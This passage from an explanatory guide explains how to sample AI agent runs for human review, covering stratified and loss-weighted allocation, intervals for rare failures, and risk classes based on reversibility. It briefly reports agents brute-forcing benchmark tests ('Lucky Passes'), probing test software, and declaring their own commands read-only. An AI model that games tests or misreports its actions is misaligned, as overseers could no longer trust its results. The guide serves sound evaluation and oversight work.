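Liu, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores*, measured how much harm a wrong guess can do. They took datasets in which people had already judged every output, hid the judgements, and revealed only those selected under each sampling plan. In one test, they sorted 1,000 answers from each of 19 question-answering systems into ten strata by automatic score. They then used the scores to guess where human verdicts would vary most, and divided 250 reviews among the strata accordingly.

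Compared with proportional allocation, this plan reduced the mean squared error (the average squared distance between the estimate and the true value) for 13 of the 19 systems. The change in error ranged from a 49.5% decrease to a 71.7% increase. In the best case, human verdicts didn't vary within the five lowest strata, so the plan could safely move reviews elsewhere. In the worst case, the top stratum had nearly perfect scores and the plan cut its reviews from 25 to five, although people accepted only 77% of its answers.

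A *pilot*, a small first round of reviews, can help estimate how much failures vary within each stratum, but it can easily miss rare failures. If the retailer reviews 20 runs from each stratum, it has a 29% chance of finding no failures among runs with a warning sign and an 82% chance of finding none among the rest. When it finds none in a stratum, the estimated S_h is zero, and Neyman's formula assigns that stratum no further reviews. *When and How to Pilot* (2026) describes the same problem in experiments that compare two groups. If one group's pilot results are all identical, the formula assigns all remaining participants to the other group. Cai and Rafi (2022), in *On the Performance of the Neyman Allocation with Small Pilots*, showed that Neyman allocation based on a small pilot can be less precise than an even split.

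Reusing the pilot's results creates another problem. If a stratum happens to show few failures in the pilot, it gets few additional reviews to correct the misleadingly low result. A misleadingly high result is diluted more, because it leads to more reviews. When Liu, Zou and colleagues used a pilot to set the later quotas and then pooled all the reviews, their 95% confidence intervals contained the true value only 75% to 91% of the time, depending on the system.

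Several precautions help:

- **Use earlier weeks.** The retailer can base this week's allocation on last month's reviews. It then fixes the numbers before seeing any of this week's verdicts, so the results can't influence their own weights.
- **Stay close to proportional.** Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation*, add 0.75 to each stratum's estimated standard deviation before dividing up the reviews. Since S_h can't exceed 0.5 for a yes-or-no verdict, no stratum's sampling rate can then be more than 1.67 times another's. With the true rates, their rule would give the retailer about 26, 110 and 264 reviews and a standard error of 0.81 points. It gives up about half of Neyman's advantage over a simple random sample in return for protection against a bad guess.
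- **Start with the simple plan.** With no relevant past reviews, Liu, Zou and colleagues recommend proportional allocation.

Neyman's formula can also assign a stratum more reviews than it has runs, as *Toward More Effective Human Evaluation for Machine Translation* (2022) points out. The team should then review every run in that stratum and divide the leftover reviews among the other strata.

### Small strata and strata with no failures

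Using too many strata can make an estimate less accurate. When Liu, Zou and colleagues divided 100 reviews among 40 strata, 30 of the strata got only two reviews each, and halving the number of score groups gave a more accurate estimate. They suggest trying five to ten, or fewer when the budget is small.

Every stratum needs at least one review for the estimate to be unbiased, and at least two for the team to estimate the variance from the sample alone. With only two, the standard error is very unreliable. *Proof* (2021), a paper on estimating averages from large databases, warns that intervals may be too narrow if any stratum has fewer than about 30 samples. The easiest safeguard is to set a minimum number of reviews per stratum. *Say One Thing, Do Another?* (2025), a study of agents that operate phones, gives each stratum its minimum first and divides the rest proportionally.

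When failures are rare, the usual variance formula can understate uncertainty even for a fairly large stratum. Under Neyman allocation, the retailer has a 15% chance of finding no failures in its 187 reviews of remaining runs. If it finds none, the formula's term for that stratum is 0 × (1 − 0)/187 = 0, as if the team had proved that none of the 7,000 runs failed.

Suppose reviewers find 11 failures in 54 high-consequence runs, 10 in 159 runs with a warning sign, and none in the other 187. The usual formula gives an estimated overall failure rate of 2.6%, with a 95% interval of 1.5% to 3.7%. All of that interval's uncertainty comes from the two strata where reviewers found failures.

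Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, tested the usual interval on simulated benchmark results. (The CLT is the central limit theorem, which justifies the interval for large samples.) With 100 questions, the nominal 95% interval contained the true value 92.5% of the time. When a model gets every question right or every question wrong, the interval has no width at all. They recommend two replacements: the Wilson interval, or a Bayesian interval, which combines the data with an initial belief about the rate. Starting from the belief that every rate from 0% to 100% is equally likely, the possible rates after the reviews follow a Beta distribution, with parameters

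1 + failures and 1 + passes.

For 0 failures in 187 reviews, this gives a 95% interval that extends to about 1.9%. The Wilson interval and the exact (Clopper–Pearson) interval both extend to 2.0%. The exact interval guarantees at least its stated coverage at any sample size, but it is often wider than necessary. *Uncertainty Quantification and Confidence Intervals for Naive Rare-Event Estimators* (2023) found that the Wilson interval can fall short of its stated coverage for very rare events, so the exact interval is the safer choice when a team wants to claim that a serious failure is rare.

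Each of these intervals describes one stratum. To get an interval for the whole week, a computer can draw one possible failure rate from each stratum's Beta distribution, multiply each rate by its stratum's W_h, and add the results. It repeats this thousands of times and takes the middle 95% of the totals. In the example, the interval is roughly 2.0% to 4.6%, which allows for failures among the 7,000 remaining runs.

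Starting with the belief that all failure rates are equally likely is like adding one imaginary failure and one imaginary pass to every stratum. This hardly matters with 187 reviews, but for a stratum with no failures in 20 reviews, it produces an average estimated failure rate of 4.5%. A team with many small strata and rare failures should start from the rates it saw in earlier weeks.

An assumption-free bound is also possible. *CleanScore* (2026), a method for auditing benchmarks, reports such a bound alongside the usual interval but cautions that it can be too wide to be useful. For the retailer's yes-or-no verdicts under Neyman allocation, the same kind of bound would extend about 7.5 percentage points either side of the estimate, which is of little help when the failure rate is 3%.

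### Turning a famous failure into a rate

Strata also let the team measure a failure it knows only from an anecdote, such as the premature exchange in the Rossi run. The team can use the anecdote to decide what to search for.

The log records every tool call, so the retailer can search all 10,000 runs for two or more attempts to exchange items from the same order. Suppose it finds 120 matches. These become one stratum, and the other 9,880 runs become another. (A team that keeps its original three strata would split each of them the same way.) A simple random sample of 400 runs would contain about five matches. The team decides instead to review 40 matches and 360 non-matches.

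Reviewers find that 24 of the 40 matches are premature exchanges. The others are harmless, such as a repeated call after a network error. The estimate for the stratum is 60% of 120, or 72 runs.

The team also has to review non-matches because the search can miss cases. An agent might exchange the keyboard and then tell the customer that the thermostat can't be exchanged, without making a second call. If reviewers find one such case in the 360 non-matches they review, it represents 9,880/360 ≈ 27 runs. That brings the estimated total to about 99 a week, or 1% of all runs.

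Nearly all of the uncertainty comes from that single case. The exact interval for the non-matches runs from about one failure to about 150. If reviewers had found none, the upper limit from the rule of three would still have been 82 failures. To narrow the interval, the team could look for a second pattern, such as a customer who mentions two items when the agent exchanges only one, and make those runs a stratum too.

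*RealCompanion* (2026), a benchmark built from long-running conversations, tests how well models handle messages that require memory of earlier ones. The original sample, drawn without regard to memory, had 1,169 usable messages, of which only 40 required it. The researchers then searched the 11,581 messages they hadn't used and added 364 confirmed cases. This gave them plenty of cases for comparing models, but they calculated rates for ordinary traffic only from the original sample, because the added messages had all been chosen for matching the search.

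### Methods that look similar

*Quota sampling* also fixes a number for each group. A manager might tell reviewers to read 54 high-consequence runs, 159 with a warning sign and 187 others, and let them choose the runs. The totals match the Neyman plan, but reviewers may pick short transcripts or the ones at the top of the list. Nobody knows the inclusion probabilities, so the standard error formula doesn't apply. MacEwan University's *Sampling*, a textbook chapter, therefore classifies quota sampling as a non-probability method and stratified sampling as a probability method.

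Neyman argued against a related practice, *purposive selection*, in which researchers chose areas whose averages matched those of the country. The Italian statisticians Corrado Gini and Luigi Galvani had chosen 29 of Italy's 214 districts this way and were unhappy with the estimates. *Sample survey theory and methods*, a history of the field, credits Neyman's paper with laying the foundations of probability sampling.

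In *cluster sampling*, the team draws whole groups at random and reads runs inside them, such as ten runs from each of 40 customers. This can save time because a reviewer learns each customer's history once for all ten runs. But runs from the same customer tend to resemble each other, so they provide less information than ten unrelated runs. With m runs per cluster and a correlation of ρ between runs in the same cluster, the variance is about 1 + (m − 1)ρ times that of a simple random sample. A correlation of just 0.1 would raise the retailer's standard error from 0.88 to 1.21 points. Unlike good strata, which contain similar runs, good clusters contain a mixture.

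In *post-stratification*, the team draws a simple random sample first and sorts it into strata afterwards. Suppose the 400 runs happen to include 28 high-consequence ones instead of the expected 20, along with 98 with a warning sign and 274 others. Reviewers find six, six and three failures. The raw rate is 15/400, or 3.75%, which is inflated by the extra high-consequence runs. Weighting each stratum by its true share gives

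0.05 × 6/28 + 0.25 × 6/98 + 0.70 × 3/274 ≈ 3.4%.

Post-stratification has a standard error of about 0.86 points, nearly as low as that of proportional allocation. It is useful when a team has already drawn its sample, or when sorting every run would take a lot of work. *Some Stratified Sampling Plans in Replicated Designs* (1959) describes a plan in which the researcher classifies only the units in the sample and keeps them all. The team still needs to know the size of each stratum, and it can't review more high-consequence runs than the random sample happened to include.

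*Active learning* selects examples that will improve a model when people label them, often those the model is least certain about. A team could use it to train a better grader, but the failure rate among the selected runs wouldn't be a valid estimate of the overall failure rate, because the method seeks out unusual cases and often gives easy ones no chance of selection. *Active testing* uses similar signals to estimate performance, so every output needs a known, non-zero chance of selection. Some versions set that chance separately for each output from a continuous score. Liu, Liu and colleagues instead ran a smaller model ten times on each test question, sorted the questions into five strata by how much its answers varied, and drew at random within each. In tests with 70 labels, their method reduced the mean squared error by up to 28% compared with simple random sampling.

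## Risk: sampling by the harm an error could do

So far, all failures have counted equally. Sending $2,000 to the wrong customer and forgetting to mention a delivery date each add one to the retailer's 320 weekly failures. The retailer has a stratum of high-consequence runs, but its team still needs a rule to decide which runs belong there and a way to make failures there count more in the result.

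For sampling purposes, a run's *risk* is the harm an error in it would cause, regardless of how likely the error is. A $2,000 refund is high-risk even if the agent almost never gets one wrong.

Many people define risk to include how likely the harm is. *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (2026), a proposed design for agent software, defines it as the probability of harm times its impact times the range of people or assets exposed. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) describes a risk score that predicts how likely a code change is to cause an incident. Such definitions suit software that decides whether an action may go ahead. They are awkward for sampling, because the team is trying to measure the failure rate, which already enters the allocation formula through S_h. Including a guess at the failure rate in the risk figure would count it twice. Anthropic's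 *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) uses a scale closer to the definition here, from 1 for actions with no consequences if something goes wrong to 10 for those that could do substantial harm.

As with any stratum, the team has to assign a run's risk level before anyone judges the run. It could base the level on the size of a refund, for example, but not on a verdict such as Transluce's "severe" label for coding sessions.

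### Assigning risk from the log

The most useful fact in the log is usually whether anyone can undo what the agent did. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, sort tool calls into five classes:

| Class | What it would take to undo the action | Example at the retailer |
|---|---|---|
| R0 | Nothing, because the action had no outside effect | Looking up an order |
| R1 | Restoring a saved earlier state | Editing a delivery note when the old text is on file |
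| R2 | A further action with a known, limited cost | Cancelling an order that the agent can place again |
| R3 | A person, an outside process or open-ended effort | Changing who has access to a customer's account |
| R4 | Nobody can undo it | Emailing one customer's address to another |

An action belongs in R1 only if somebody saved the earlier state in full, the agent already has permission to restore it, and no outsider has seen or acted on the change. The tool's name alone therefore doesn't determine the class. When no rule covers a call, Waghmare and Sufi put it in R4, which is a sensible default for sampling too. A run can take the class of its most serious call.

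The harm an error does depends only partly on whether it can be reversed. A retailer can refund a double charge, but the customer may have missed a rent payment in the meantime. A thank-you email can't be unsent, but an error in one usually does little harm.

Risk also depends on permissions and data. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) grades twelve kinds of action mainly by reversibility, but allows a higher rating when a read-only agent has access to sensitive data. A combination of calls can also be riskier than any single call. Once an agent has read data, Waghmare and Sufi's software assigns R4 to any call that could send data outside, unless the destination is on an approved list.

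The harm from an error also depends on who would suffer it. Xu, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable*, estimate insurable losses from agents' logs using fixed rules that account for how far damage could spread and what the customer has at stake. In their scheme, the same write action can be harmless for an analyst, costly for a software company and catastrophic in financial operations.

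Finally, the log may record that a person approved the step. Approval gives someone a chance to stop the agent's error before it does harm, though it doesn't make a wrong payment any smaller. How much weight it deserves depends on what the person knew. In the Rossi run, the customer confirmed the keyboard exchange without realising that it would use up the only exchange allowed on his order. An approval setting is weaker evidence than a recorded approval. Anthropic found that new users of its coding agent let it act without asking in about 20% of sessions, while users who had completed 750 sessions did so in more than 40%.

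Official guidance uses similar factors. In its framework for companies that deploy agents, Singapore's government agency IMDA assesses the risk of an agent's actions by their scope, their reversibility and the agent's autonomy.

A list of actions can still miss harm caused by inaction. If a customer reports a hijacked account and the agent only apologises, the log shows no action. Xu and colleagues note that customer-service runs with little activity sometimes fail because the agent didn't act. The team should therefore look at what the customer asked for as well as what the agent did.

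### Three awkward cases

Consider an agent that answers a patient's question about a drug dose. It only reads, so every tool call is in R0. Under Xu and colleagues' rules, a read-only action can't produce an insurable loss, whatever else is true of it. That may be reasonable for an insurer concerned with damaged databases, but a patient who takes the wrong dose can't undo it. A team that uses the harm definition would call the run high-risk because of its subject and the person affected. Anthropic's scores point the same way: calls that retrieved patients' medical records averaged 4.4 out of 10 for risk, while autonomous cryptocurrency trades averaged 2.2. (Anthropic couldn't tell whether the trades were real.)

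Deleting a file of software tests can be low-risk, even though "delete" sounds irreversible. If a coding agent deletes the file and the project's version history has a copy, a developer can restore it in seconds, so the run is low-risk unless something else happened in the meantime. If the agent also released the software, a bug that the tests would have caught may already have reached users, and restoring the file won't help them. Restoring a file can also destroy other work. In Waghmare and Sufi's experiments, restoring an old copy of a whole file erased a colleague's later edits in all eight trials that included such edits.

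The third case is a refund that is $3 too large, issued 10,000 times. If 10,000 runs each issue one such refund, each run is low-risk because an error in it costs $3. The $30,000 total is still serious, but it belongs in the estimate of total harm, which multiplies the loss per failure by the number of failures. If a single run issues all 10,000 refunds, an error in that run costs $30,000, so the run is high-risk. Classifying runs by their largest single payment would miss this, so teams should use the total paid out per run.

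### From failure rate to total harm

Once the team has a loss figure for each stratum, it can ask how much harm the agent does, as well as how often it fails. Let L_h be the average loss per failure in stratum h. The retailer's team decides on 100 for high-consequence runs, 10 for runs with a warning sign and 1 for the rest. The unit doesn't matter for the allocation, but one unit might be $10. (The middle figure is the shakiest, because a warning sign says more about the chance of failure than about its cost.)

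The week's harm is then 100 × 100 + 150 × 10 + 70 × 1 = 11,570 units. High-consequence runs account for 31% of the failures but 86% of the harm.

The estimate of harm per run is

Σ W_h L_h p̂_h.

Multiplying a stratum's failure rate by L_h also multiplies its standard deviation by L_h, so the plan with the smallest standard error is Neyman allocation with one extra factor:

n_h = n × W_h L_h S_h / Σ W_j L_j S_j.

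For the retailer, the three products are 2.00, 0.59 and 0.07. The 400 reviews therefore divide into about 300, 89 and 11.

| Plan | Reviews per stratum | Standard error of failure rate | Standard error of weekly harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple random | Left to chance | 0.88 points | 4,900 units |
| Neyman | 54, 159, 187 | 0.75 points | 2,600 units |
| Loss-weighted | 300, 89, 11 | 2.2 points | 980 units |
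| Compromise | 200, 100, 100 | 0.93 points | 1,240 units |

The harm column includes the finite-population correction. Without it, the loss-weighted figure would be about 1,330, because the calculation would not account for the team reading 60% of the high-consequence runs.

Loss weighting makes the estimate of harm five times as precise as a simple random sample does, but it makes any single week's estimate of the failure rate nearly useless. The team reviews only 11 of the 7,000 remaining runs, so it has a 90% chance of finding no failures there and reporting an overall rate of around 2.5%. A single failure there would represent 636 runs and push the reported rate to about 8.9%. The weekly estimates would still average out to the right rate over many weeks.

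The compromise plan in the last row gives up some precision on harm but estimates the failure rate almost as precisely as a simple random sample. Most teams will want both estimates, so they should probably start with a similar plan.

The formula assumes that all failures in a stratum cause the same loss. If they don't, the team should replace L_h S_h with the standard deviation of the loss per run, counting a passing run as zero. Suppose half of the high-consequence failures cause a loss of 20 units and the other half 180. The average loss per failure is still 100, but the standard deviation rises from 40 to about 54, and the stratum's allocation rises from 300 reviews to about 321. If the team can tell the two kinds of failure apart in the log, splitting the stratum is better.

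### When to read every run in a stratum

Financial auditors face a similar choice. PCAOB's *AS 2315*, the US standard for audit sampling, requires them to examine every item for which they can't justify the risk of sampling. Its example is an item whose error could by itself reach the largest total error the auditor will tolerate. If the retailer could tolerate $5,000 a week in wrong refunds, its reviewers would read every run that paid out $5,000 or more.

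The allocation formula can lead to the same decision. Suppose 60 of the retailer's 500 high-consequence runs fail at the same 20% rate as the others but could each cause a loss of 1,000 units, ten times as much. If the team makes them a separate stratum, the formula gives them 199 reviews, more than three times the number of runs. The team should read all 60 and divide the other 340 reviews among the remaining three strata, giving them about 247, 83 and 10 before any adjustment for the failure rate.

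When the team reads every run in a stratum, each run has a weight of 1 and the stratum adds nothing to the standard error. The team adds the harm found there to the weighted estimate from the sampled strata. The PCAOB prescribes the same addition for errors in accounts.

Full review also lets the team repair the damage. If reviewers read one in five large refunds, they can estimate how many went to the wrong person, but they won't know which of the unread ones did. When the team can still recall a payment or warn a patient, the chance to do so may be a stronger reason to read everything than any gain in precision.

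Reviewing every item in a stratum doesn't prevent reviewers from making mistakes. The PCAOB warns that an auditor may examine every item and still fail to recognise an error. A stratum is too large for full review if reviewers would have to rush to finish it. The retailer also couldn't review all 500 high-consequence runs, because it can do only 400 reviews.

*Evaluating and Auditing AI Outputs*, a university teaching text, similarly recommends human review of a small fraction of low-stakes AI outputs, such as summaries of internal documents, but says that medical, legal, financial and safety-critical uses may need a person to review every output. The *Thematic review* by the FRC, Britain's audit regulator, lists picking specific items as a third option besides full examination and sampling. An auditor who does this learns about those items but can't project the result to the others, just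 as a team can't get a failure rate from its known failures.

Meta has gone further and removed human review from many low-risk code changes. By May 2026, its automated system had reviewed more than 535,000 changes and released over 331,000. The company sets different risk thresholds for different sources of code, and changes to code that falls under financial-reporting law always go to people, however safe they look. Unlike the risk score, this last rule is based on the harm an error could do. Adams and colleagues report that changes reviewed by the system caused incidents at one-fiftieth the rate of other changes. But the system had picked them because they were unlikely to cause trouble, so the comparison can't show that it reviews code as well as people do. To measure failures, a team also needs evidence about the changes nobody reads, such as the incidents and reversals Meta tracks.

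### How agents' real actions divide by risk

The high-risk stratum is probably small. The best public evidence comes from Anthropic, which analysed a random sample of 998,481 tool calls by its customers' agents. Only 0.8% appeared to be irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. About 80% of all the calls came from agents with at least one apparent safeguard, and 73% seemed to have a person involved in some way.

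Claude, Anthropic's own model, assigned these labels from the context of each call. In manual checks, it sometimes labeled calls as having human involvement when they had none, so the 73% is probably too high. Some of the riskiest calls seem to have been security tests. Nearly half of the calls were for software engineering, and agents that make many calls, as coding agents do, were more likely to be sampled.

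The 0.8% figure also refers to tool calls, but the retailer reviews runs. If each run makes 20 calls and no run contains more than one irreversible call, 0.8% of calls means 16% of runs. If the irreversible calls cluster in a few runs, the share of runs is much lower. In *InfraBench* (2026), a test of agents that manage computer infrastructure, researchers flagged 27 of 16,511 commands as risky, or 0.16%, but those 27 came from 16 of 515 trials, or 3.1%. Most of the flags were for probing the test software, and only three were for destructive operations on files. The researchers caution that these numbers aren't a calibrated rate, partly because they had no complete record of the commands they had cleared.

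Few of the actions that change something are irreversible. In *EPISTEME* (2026), two models completed 400 coding runs with 6,998 tool calls, 30% of which changed files or other parts of the system. The agents mostly used the command line to read and run tests, and they declared 96.3% of those commands read-only. A team that used these declarations as risk labels would be relying on the system under review.

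Irreversibility looks much more common when counting available tools. Among 536 tools that Waghmare and Sufi classified, 62.1% had no outside effect and 21.5% were irreversible. The gap between 21.5% and Anthropic's 0.8% arises partly because agents evidently don't use all tools equally often, and partly because the two studies judged reversibility differently. A team should set the size of its high-risk stratum by counting what the agent did, rather than from a list of its permissions.

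*How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026), a study for the UK AI Security Institute, tracked public tools and found that the share of downloads going to tools that act, rather than read or analyse, rose from 27% in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026. Most of these tools supported medium-stakes work such as editing files. Finance was the exception, with unusually many tools for high-stakes work. The number of published tool packages that could make payments grew from 47 to 1,578 in just over a year. Download counts don't measure how often agents call a tool, but the trend is a reason to recount the strata every week.

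### Uncertain losses, wrong labels and small harms

A team has to set these losses by judgement, because it can't know that one failure is 100 times as bad as another. Leaving the losses out treats all failures as equally bad, which is also a judgement and usually a worse one. People who bear the losses from an agent's mistakes need such figures anyway. *agent-risk* (2026), a method for assessing changes to agents, starts from the needs of insurers, certifiers and others who want a stated loss, with its evidence and uncertainty, before the agent acts.

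The allocation is also fairly insensitive to errors in the assumed losses. If the retailer's team had assigned a loss of 50 to a high-consequence failure when the right figure was 100, it would have divided its reviews into about 240, 143 and 17. The standard error of the harm, calculated with the correct losses, would have been about 1,060 units, only 8% above the minimum. But the estimate of total harm depends heavily on the assumed losses. With a loss of 50, the week's harm falls from 11,570 units to 6,570. The team should therefore publish the failure rate for each stratum next to the total, so that anyone who disagrees about the losses can substitute their own.

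Risk labels can be wrong too. In Waghmare and Sufi's study, Sufi checked a selection of tools against their draft labels, mostly by approving ratings that an AI system had proposed. Of 148 ratings, 75 matched the draft, 67 were higher and six were lower. Sufi was a co-author and saw the AI's suggestions, so these figures don't measure accuracy, but they show how much ratings depend on how the definitions are read. Labels from tool makers may not resolve such disagreements. When the researchers converted the makers' hints into the study's five classes, the result differed from the draft label for 118 of 481 tools. By contrast, experts accepted 295 of 300 loss labels produced by Xu and colleagues' fixed rules, although it is easier to accept a label as reasonable than to arrive at the same one independently.

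A wrong label doesn't bias the estimate, provided that reviewers record the actual loss from each failure they find and every run had a known chance of selection. But it can make the estimate unstable. Suppose a run that lost 100 units was put in the retailer's lowest stratum by mistake. Its weight under the loss-weighted plan is 636, so sampling it adds 63,600 units to the estimate for a week whose true total is under 12,000. In most weeks, no such run is sampled, and the estimate leaves that harm out. With 100 reviews in the stratum, the same run would add 7,000. The team must keep the run in its original stratum after reading it, because that stratum determined its inclusion probability. It should correct the rule for the following week.

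The hardest objection is that many small harms can outweigh a few large ones. The formula accounts for numbers through W_h, but it can't include a loss the team has overlooked. Small failures are easy to undervalue because each one looks trivial. If an ordinary failure at the retailer sometimes drives a customer away, so that its average loss is 20 units instead of 1, the best allocation changes from 300, 89 and 11 to about 201, 60 and 140.

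Small harms can also add up quickly when one cause affects many runs. If an update raised the failure rate among the remaining runs from 1% to 10%, the retailer would have 630 more failures a week. A team that reviewed 11 of those runs would have a 31% chance of seeing no failures, while a team that reviewed 100 would almost certainly see at least one.

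## Length and tool use: what the shape of a run reveals

Sampling by risk puts more reviewers on runs where an error would do harm, but most of those runs are fine. To find runs that are more likely to have gone wrong, teams often look at how long a run was and how the agent used its tools. A simple program can count the messages and tool calls in all 10,000 of the retailer's weekly runs without a language model. However, a run may be long or clumsy just because the task was hard.

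### Counting messages, steps and calls

The length of a run can be measured in turns, steps, tokens or elapsed time. Measures of tool use include the number and type of calls, errors, repeated calls and calls that change data. Each measure has a plausible link to failure but can also have a harmless explanation.

| Measure | Why it may go with failure | Harmless explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Turns | The customer keeps correcting the agent | The customer wanted several things |
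| Steps | The agent has lost its way | The agent was checking its work |
| Tokens | An early instruction is now far back in the context | A tool returned a long document |
| Elapsed time | The agent kept waiting for a broken tool | The customer went to lunch |
| Number of calls | The agent is trying things at random | The order had 12 items |
| Type of call | The tool doesn't suit the request | The request was unusual |
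| Errors | The agent sent the wrong details | The tool was briefly down |
| Repeated calls | The agent is stuck in a loop | It was waiting for a status to change |
| Calls that change data | There are more chances to change the wrong thing | The customer asked for many changes |

A run can be short on one measure and long on another. *DeployBench* (2026), which tests agents on setting up research software, measured length in three ways. Grok-4.20 averaged only 10.4 commands per task but 115.3 operations, because it chained many operations into each command. A team should therefore choose one unit and use it throughout. The number of tokens in the transcript is probably the best choice for predicting reading time.

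### Picking transcripts by length or by signals

Chen, Hafeez and Paracha (2026), in *Signals*, tested whether length is a good way to choose transcripts. They work at the cloud company DigitalOcean, and they used published runs of several agents on τ-bench, the source of the Rossi run. They selected 100 transcripts in each of three ways:

- **At random**, from the whole pool.
- **By length**, from the runs with at least 10 messages from the user.
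- **By signals**, using a score built from fixed rules. Some rules search the conversation for corrections, near-identical replies, requests for a human or thanks. Others search the tool calls for useless results and loops.

Three annotators who knew agents well then labelled all 300 transcripts without knowing how each had been chosen. They labelled a transcript informative if it contained enough evidence for a developer to form at least one plausible idea for improving the agent, and settled disagreements by majority vote.

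| Selection | Informative | Failed runs in the 100 | Informative among failed runs | Informative among successful runs | Informative, reweighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 54% | 37 | 75.7% | 41.3% | 54.0% |
| Length | 74% | 70 | 84.3% | 50.0% | 62.7% |
| Signals | 82% | 52 | 96.2% | 66.7% | 77.6% |

Failed runs are more often informative, so a method can score well by picking more of them. The last column removes this advantage by reweighting every method's results to the random sample's mix of 37% failures and 63% successes. For length, the reweighted rate is 0.37 × 84.3% + 0.63 × 50.0% = 62.7%. This reduces length's lead over random selection from 20 percentage points to 8.7, while the lead for signals falls only from 28 to 23.6.

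Both methods clearly beat random selection on the unadjusted figures. Signals did better than length overall, 82% against 74%, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.232). It was significant among failed runs.

For a team looking for failures, length did better than signals in the table. It found 70 failures and signals found 52, a difference that chance is unlikely to explain (p ≈ 0.01). Chen and colleagues designed their signals to find instructive successes as well as failures, including successes in which the agent broke a policy or used its tools inefficiently. "Informative" measures usefulness to developers, and none of these percentages estimates a failure rate.

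The users were also language models, which may not give up or express thanks the way real customers do. Most of the differences came from the retail tasks, where 35% of the transcripts selected at random were informative, compared with 66% of those selected by length and 78% of those selected by signals. On the airline tasks, all three methods scored between 86% and 96%. The annotators often disagreed about borderline transcripts, and the rules can't identify a run that reads smoothly but is wrong.

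Selection by length produced 1.37 times as many informative transcripts as random selection (74 against 54), but the study did not account for reading time. If the transcripts selected by length took more than 37% longer to read than the random ones, random selection would have produced more informative transcripts per hour.

The two methods can differ on a single case. In the Rossi run, the agent sent seven messages, so the customer can't have written the ten that the length rule requires, and that rule would have excluded the run. A rule based on failed tool calls would have flagged the second exchange.

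A team can estimate a failure rate with such signals by putting the runs with at least one signal in one stratum and sampling from both that stratum and the remaining runs.

### Do failed runs take longer, or do hard tasks?

The best evidence on length comes from software agents. *Beyond Resolution Rates* (Mehtiyev and Assunção, 2026) analysed 9,374 runs in which 19 agents attempted the same 500 software repairs. It compared failed and successful runs in two ways and got opposite results.

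For each of the 19 agents, failed runs were longer on average than successful ones across all the tasks, by between 14% and 112%. The pattern reversed when different agents were compared on the same task. On the 416 tasks that some agents solved and others didn't, successful runs averaged 44.0 steps and failed ones 39.6, and the successful runs were longer on 263 of those tasks.

The results are compatible because length depends on both the task and the agent. Every agent took more steps on harder tasks, which are also the ones agents fail most often. On any one task, though, the more capable agents often spent extra steps reading the code and testing their changes. Neither comparison isolates the effect of length, because difficulty varies in the first and the agent varies in the second. Isolating it would take many runs of the same agent on the same task, and this dataset had only one.

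Mehtiyev and Assunção conclude that nobody should use length alone to detect failures. This is good advice for building an alarm, but a stratum doesn't have to identify the cause of a failure. Length can still define useful strata even if the retailer's long runs fail more often only because the requests were hard, and the weights keep the estimate unbiased either way. The retailer runs one agent on a mixture of requests, so the comparison within each agent is the relevant one for its team.

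The confounding does matter when a team interprets the results. If a new version of the agent takes 20% more steps, the team can't conclude that it is worse, because the agent may be checking its work more carefully or customers may have brought harder problems. Pressing the agent to take fewer steps could then remove those checks without making the problems any easier.

A fixed cut-off also becomes outdated when the agent changes. *Interpreting Coding Agents Through Their Behavioral Trajectories* (Badertdinov and Golubev, 2026) measured 143,209 runs by 125 combinations of model, software and settings. Claude Opus 4.8 averaged 31.3 actions per run at its lowest reasoning setting and 54.4 at its highest. Most of the extra actions were reading and exploring, and the number of actions after the last useful one didn't grow. GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 12.8 actions, compared with 24.4 for the older GPT-5.4.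 If a team defined a long run as one with more than 40 actions, raising the reasoning setting could move a large share of its runs into the long-run stratum.

It is safer to define long runs as, say, the longest 15% for each agent version and request type. The team should still record actual lengths, because a percentile cut-off would hide a general increase in run length.

If difficulty explains the link between length and failure, a team may do better to stratify by difficulty directly. *Trajectory-Aware Benchmark Subset Selection for Cost-Efficient Software Engineering Agent Regression Testing* (Ayyad, Wang and colleagues, 2026) estimates an agent's success rate on a benchmark by running only 5% or 10% of the tasks. Grouping tasks by whether earlier runs had passed, failed or varied, then sampling proportionally, reduced the median error by 31% to 51% compared with random selection. The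 retailer's customers don't repeat a fixed list of tasks, but its team can group requests by type and use each type's failure rate from earlier weeks as a measure of difficulty.

### Errors matter less than what follows them

A failed tool call can be a surprisingly poor indicator of whether a run failed. *Failure as a Process* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,794 runs in which agents worked through a computer's command line. Visible error signals appeared in 74% of the successful runs and 72% of the failed ones. On these figures, runs with an error signal failed about 65% of the time and runs without one about 68%, so sorting runs by whether they contained an error would not have helped reviewers find the failures.

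Agents that eventually succeeded responded to at least one error signal in 92% of cases, compared with 37% for those that failed. Successful recoveries were also shorter, with a median of 5 steps, compared with 12 for failed attempts.

A program can't easily judge whether an agent took an error seriously, but it can measure some of the symptoms. Badertdinov and Golubev define two useful measures for coding agents. *Consecutive repeated failures* are back-to-back failed attempts at essentially the same action. The *unproductive tail* is the number of actions after the last successful edit or passing test. For the retailer, the tail would be the number of tool calls after the last successful change to an order. In the Rossi run, the tail is three of the seven calls: finding a thermostat, failing to exchange it and passing the customer to a colleague.

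Other studies also link repetition to failure, but not strongly enough for repetition alone to show that a run failed. In DeployBench, failed runs spent more time on repeated attempts to install or build software and less time inspecting the computer first. *AGENTLENS* (Sahoo, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) found that cyclic patterns were 32% more common in failed coding runs than in successful ones. That difference is large enough to make repetition useful for defining a stratum, but the stratum will still include many successful runs.

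### Passing the tests by a bad route

Some poor runs produce the right result. Sahoo and colleagues looked for these among 1,136 runs in which coding agents had passed a benchmark's tests. They labelled each step as exploring, making changes, checking or bookkeeping. To score a run, they merged at least five other successful runs of the same task into a map of known routes to a solution. They then used a formula to compare the run with the map and score its quality from 0 to 100. They called a run that scored below 47 a "Lucky Pass".

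There were 122 Lucky Passes, or 10.7% of the passing runs. The share ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 23.2% for GPT-4.1.

| Type of Lucky Pass | Runs | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 42 | The agent kept trying until something worked |
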